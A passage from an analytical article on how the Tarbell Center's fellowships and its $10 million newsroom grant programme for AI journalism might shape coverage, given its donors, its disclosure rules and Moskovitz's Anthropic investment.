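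Scott and colleagues use an older distinction between operational autonomy, which is journalists' control over daily editorial work, and allocative autonomy, which is a news organisation's control over its goals and resources. The distinction helps explain why the two sides in the Tarbell dispute often failed to address each other's arguments. Crosson and Bajekal were defending operational autonomy. A free reporter to cover AI leaves that autonomy intact but makes AI coverage much cheaper for a newsroom than other uses of its resources.

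### How the money could affect coverage

Nobody has produced evidence that Tarbell or a donor ordered, blocked or altered a fellow's story. Most assurances that this did not happen come from people with a reason to deny it, but OpenAI and the Examiner had a strong reason to publicise such a case, and neither is known to have alleged one. Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which donors elsewhere called grantees to suggest stories or criticise published ones, though that research also found direct interference to be relatively uncommon.

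The choice of fellows offers more room for influence. On 12 November 2025, between the NBC article and Semafor's report, Tarbell advertised the 2026 fellowship on the EA Forum, writing that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold the major AI labs accountable. On the National Association of Black Journalists' job board, Tarbell described the fellowship's goal as building a global network of reporters who understood AI's technical and ethical dimensions. It used the same description for business journalists.

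Tarbell can recruit on the EA Forum and still judge every application without regard to ideology. But the promise of policy influence is likely to attract people who want it, and the call for applications for the NBC fellow's year still sought people concerned about AI's risks. Advertising to other journalists helps widen the pool, and host newsrooms can turn down candidates. Tarbell has not published figures on where successful applicants come from or what they believed about AI when they applied.

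Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, addressed the charge of manipulation in a personal post that autumn, which Crosson had requested but not reviewed. Bernath wrote that Tarbell was "not an advocacy org" and often funded reporting it disagreed with, partly because it was probably wrong about some things. Bernath added that critics would be right to accuse Tarbell of manipulating journalism if it filled newsrooms with people convinced that AI could end humanity and made them all write about that.

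Bernath also said Tarbell had to fund "adjacent topics" because editors wanted ordinary AI stories much more than ones about extinction, and because it was hard to tell which stories were relevant to that risk. This supports Tarbell's claim that it backs a wide range of work, but it also suggests that at least one senior staff member saw some of that range as a concession to editors.

Training could affect coverage even if Tarbell chose its fellows at random. In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center said it wanted reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a dedicated team with a deep understanding of the dangers.

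A course with those goals may well leave fellows more worried, but Hobbhahn praised their critical questions, which suggests that it does not leave them credulous. No published survey compares fellows' opinions before and after the course.

The money most clearly affects the amount of AI coverage. Tarbell pays for reporters who cover AI, so a newsroom that accepts one will usually publish more about AI, unless it would have hired such a reporter anyway. Most foundations that fund journalism mainly support coverage of their own priorities, according to the Carnegie Corporation, which has funded journalism for 60 years and says it does the same.

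In its guidelines, the American Press Institute recommends that news organisations have a process for deciding whether to accept money for a single beat, especially when the funder has an interest in related policy. Tarbell placements fit that description well, given Coefficient Giving's interest in AI policy. The host newsrooms have not said publicly whether they followed such a process.

Fellows might also soften their coverage of donors without being asked. Scott and colleagues cite Ntibinyane's study of investigative nonprofits in Africa, which found that journalists worried that funders who disliked their coverage would not renew grants. Ntibinyane called this "passive editorial interference". A Tarbell fellow hoping for a paid extension could feel similar pressure, and an editorial firewall would not remove it.

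Tani's account provides a little evidence against this, since he credited fellows with stories critical of Anthropic and described Open Philanthropy as having ties to that company. But he did not name the stories, and criticising a company with ties to a donor is easier than criticising the donor. The NBC article doesn't show whether a fellow would criticise a donor, because it presented the Future of Life Institute as a target of OpenAI's legal tactics and gave the reporter little reason to criticise it.

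## Grants to newsrooms and new disputes, 2026

According to Manifund's database, Tarbell had raised about $26 million by the autumn of 2026, including $23.1 million from Coefficient Giving in five grants. Coefficient Giving's three grants from 2023 to 2025 total $4.7 million. If the database counts all three, as it seems to, the other two total about $18.4 million, almost three times the $6.4 million that Tarbell was trying to raise in September 2025.

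| Funder | Grants | Recorded total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23.10 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2.11 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $0.59 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $0.15 million | 1% |
| Seven smaller donors | 7 | $0.04 million | under 1% |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and other donors to make. His latest gift, $807,000 for general support, came in September 2026. The database's table is ordered by date and lists this gift above every Coefficient Giving grant, so the two large grants probably came before Tarbell announced its new programme for newsrooms that October. The purposes of those two grants are unclear. The $18.4 million figure is inferred from the database's total.

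That total is not exact because the database leaves out seven donors listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide, including the Casey & Family Foundation and the Newman Family Charitable Fund. The guide does not list what they gave, but their donations may put Coefficient Giving's share a little under 89%.

The database also still includes $28,650 that Tarbell no longer has. On 24 September 2026 the Tarbell Center announced that it had returned everything it had raised through Manifund and would not use the site again, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, and pleaded guilty to fraud after both collapsed. The returned money included the donations from Hobbhahn and Abramovitch, two of Tarbell's few outside reviewers. It was only about 0.1% of Tarbell's recorded funding, but Tarbell also lost a way to raise money from people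 other than its two main funders.

Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put Coefficient Giving's commitments to charities recommended by GiveWell at $4.5 billion over three years. Its grants to Tarbell since 2023 total about half of one per cent of that. Reid also explained that the foundation and Good Ventures were giving faster because they expected other donors to give much more in the coming years. The growth in the foundation's grants to Tarbell fits that policy, though Reid was writing about global health and did not discuss journalism.

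### The institutional grants

Tarbell had planned a $500,000 pilot of grants to news organisations in 2026, but that October it promised at least $10 million. Tani (2026) broke the news on Semafor in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describing Tarbell as a nonprofit "close to the AI safety movement". Coefficient Giving will probably pay for most of the programme, given its share of Tarbell's income.

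Newsrooms and media ventures can apply for Tarbell Center grants until 11 December 2026 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). An existing outlet can use the money for a new reporting team, an investigative unit or a section on AI. Tarbell will also fund new outlets and series.

The first two grants went to projects at NPR, the American public radio network. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, received $480,000. Newton and Roose previously hosted *Hard Fork* and are making the new show in partnership with NPR. It was due to launch in October, with two free episodes a week. NPR's Power and Influence desk received $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics and money.

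*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary that an AI system drafted and an editor revised, gives further details of Tani's story. Tarbell expects most grants to be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few may reach several million. After the NPR grants, it has $9.27 million left to give away by the end of 2027. If no grant exceeds $500,000, Tarbell would need to make at least 19 more in about fifteen months. That is a much faster pace than the one Abramovitch was looking at a year earlier, when he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow too quickly.

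Abu-Fadel put Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure must cover only reporting grants, since the fellows' stipends cost more than that in 2025 alone. The *Machine Gods* grant is larger than all of those reporting grants combined.

Crosson told Semafor that strong AI coverage depended partly on newsrooms having resources, and that the new fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. The fund's priorities are broader than those for the reporting grants Roush described in June. Both lists include leading AI companies, policy, explanatory journalism, jobs and China. The October list adds investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, reports on AI incidents, and AI's "transformative potential". It drops the use of AI by governments and armed forces.

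Two of the additions come from the Tarbell Center's 2025 appeal to donors. Tarbell named Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, as an example of the lobbying it wanted reporters to examine. It also argued that expert reporters could recognise incidents that were early evidence of greater dangers, and convey the right degree of urgency to people in power. Tarbell wants such reporting partly because it expects AI's failures to get worse. An editor who applies for the money may not share that expectation, and a reporter could do valuable work on incidents without sharing it.

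### Paying an outlet instead of a fellow

A grant to an outlet gives Tarbell less control over who does the reporting than a fellowship does. The Tarbell Center selects and trains its fellows, but a newsroom with an institutional grant hires its own staff, who don't need Tarbell training or any familiarity with effective altruism. If critics are right that donors influence the news through recruitment and training, these grants should worry them less than the fellowship.

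Tarbell learns much more about the planned journalism before it awards a grant than before it places a fellow. A host newsroom can assign a fellow to almost any AI story once the placement begins. A team that applies for money to start a show has to explain what the show will be about and who will present it, so Tarbell can choose projects it expects to like without commenting on any episode. Roose and Newton had discussed AI in public for years, so Tarbell could form a good idea of their approach before it made the grant. Choosing projects this way is not improper, since every funder of journalism has to judge proposals, but an editorial firewall does not cover it.

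Grants of this size also make an outlet more dependent on its funder. At the top rate for ordinary fellows in 2026, $480,000 would pay for six placements. A newsroom that has built a team with a grant may have to dismiss people when the money runs out, whereas one that loses a fellow loses only a reporter it was not paying for. Editors who rely on a grant may therefore think harder about what the funder would like to see. Ntibinyane found this pressure among investigative nonprofits in Africa. NPR could continue without Tarbell's $250,000, but a new outlet that got most of its starting money from Tarbell might not survive without a second grant.

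According to Abu-Fadel, Roose said Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when Newton worked with it through Platformer, Newton's technology newsletter. Roose had seen the arrangement up close, but his new show had just received Tarbell's largest known grant to a news project.

### Independence and disclosure

Roush reported that recipients keep full control of editorial decisions under the grant terms. Crosson described two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Abu-Fadel also reported that Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. According to the Tarbell Center's profile on the donation site Every.org, the center does not accept anonymous gifts above that amount.

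Those rules make it fairly easy to find out who funds Tarbell, but readers have to do much of the searching themselves. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in The Dossier from June 2026, quoted the disclosure at the end of some stories that a Tarbell grant supported the work. It called AI-risk journalism an "influence operation" and complained that most readers have never heard of Tarbell and do not know what it wants.

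The Dossier's language is partisan, and the sum in its headline is well within the range of Tarbell's reporting grants. But it has a point about the note. The note names Tarbell and not the people behind it, and most readers will not look them up.

Such a line at NBC News would not have told readers that the Future of Life Institute was a Tarbell donor. A better rule would require newsrooms to name any Tarbell donor that appears in a story, and to mention Coefficient Giving whenever a group it funds plays a large part. Newsrooms would then publish more disclosures, but only on stories where the connection could affect how readers judge the reporting.

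### Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic

Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Tarbell's work, was an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, Google and other companies that Tarbell's fellows and grantees cover. Critics can therefore argue that Tarbell's main funder has a conflict of interest as well as a point of view. The conflict exists even if nobody acts on it, because a damaging story about OpenAI might send customers or investors to Anthropic and raise the value of an investment he made. Such stories are likely, since accountability reporting on leading AI companies is among Tarbell's priorities.

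Coefficient Giving's staff recommend the grants to Tarbell, Tarbell chooses the fellows and newsrooms, and editors choose the stories. For Moskovitz's investment to influence an article, he would have to pass a preference down through all of them, or some of them would have to guess his preference and act on it. Nobody has produced evidence that either has happened.

If Moskovitz keeps the profit from Anthropic, he has a private motive. Giving it to charity would remove that motive, but his foundation would still have more to give away when Anthropic did well.

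The argument is weakest for the coverage that Tarbell's critics complain about most. Stories that make people afraid of AI in general, or that lead to strict regulation of every leading developer, could hurt Anthropic along with its rivals, so an investor who only wanted to protect Anthropic shares would have little reason to fund them. Fellows have also written critically about Anthropic, as Tani noted in 2025. The argument is stronger for reporting on one competitor's failings, which could help Anthropic without making people more worried about the whole industry.

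Tarbell's wider dependence on AI wealth may matter more than any single shareholding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), a co-founder of Manifund, asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance of such a fall was probably higher than 10%. Chen suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have a great deal of money at stake in AI. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants came from Moskovitz and Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn account for about 97% of Tarbell's recorded funding. A crash could therefore leave Tarbell short of money just after newsrooms had used its grants to hire people.

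New donors may not reduce that dependence. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible additional $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving to two stock market listings. According to Chen, Anthropic had gone public by late November. If employees and early investors in AI companies become the foundation's next large donors, much of Tarbell's budget could come from the success of the companies its grantees investigate. That would give Tarbell's funders a reason to dislike alarming coverage, the opposite of the bias that the Washington Examiner and The Dossier allege.

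### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

Abu-Fadel pointed out that OpenAI has also supported journalism projects, including the American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit newsrooms, and AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, the Philadelphia nonprofit that owns the *Inquirer*. This money largely helps newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell's grants fund reporting on it. In July 2026, the Lenfest Institute's *Welcoming Chase Davis and Sonali Verma to the Lenfest AI Collaborative* introduced a technical lead and a second person who would help share the programme's lessons.

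The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a larger programme with a similar purpose. Its 2026 People-First AI Fund offers $50 million to American nonprofits that use AI, according to fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026). That is five times Tarbell's minimum pledge, but it covers community services and culture as well as public-interest media. The fund favours practical, community-led projects, such as those that make services or information easier to reach.

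Grants for using AI are less likely than Tarbell's to change how many stories a newsroom publishes about AI's dangers. Their risk is commercial instead, because a newsroom that builds its tools with an OpenAI grant may become a paying OpenAI customer. Ferrucci and Nelson also found that some foundations influenced which technology newsrooms chose.

Unlike Coefficient Giving, OpenAI is also often in the news. A newsroom that takes OpenAI's money will eventually have to cover OpenAI, and its readers will have at least as much reason to know about the payment as NBC's readers had to know about the Future of Life Institute.
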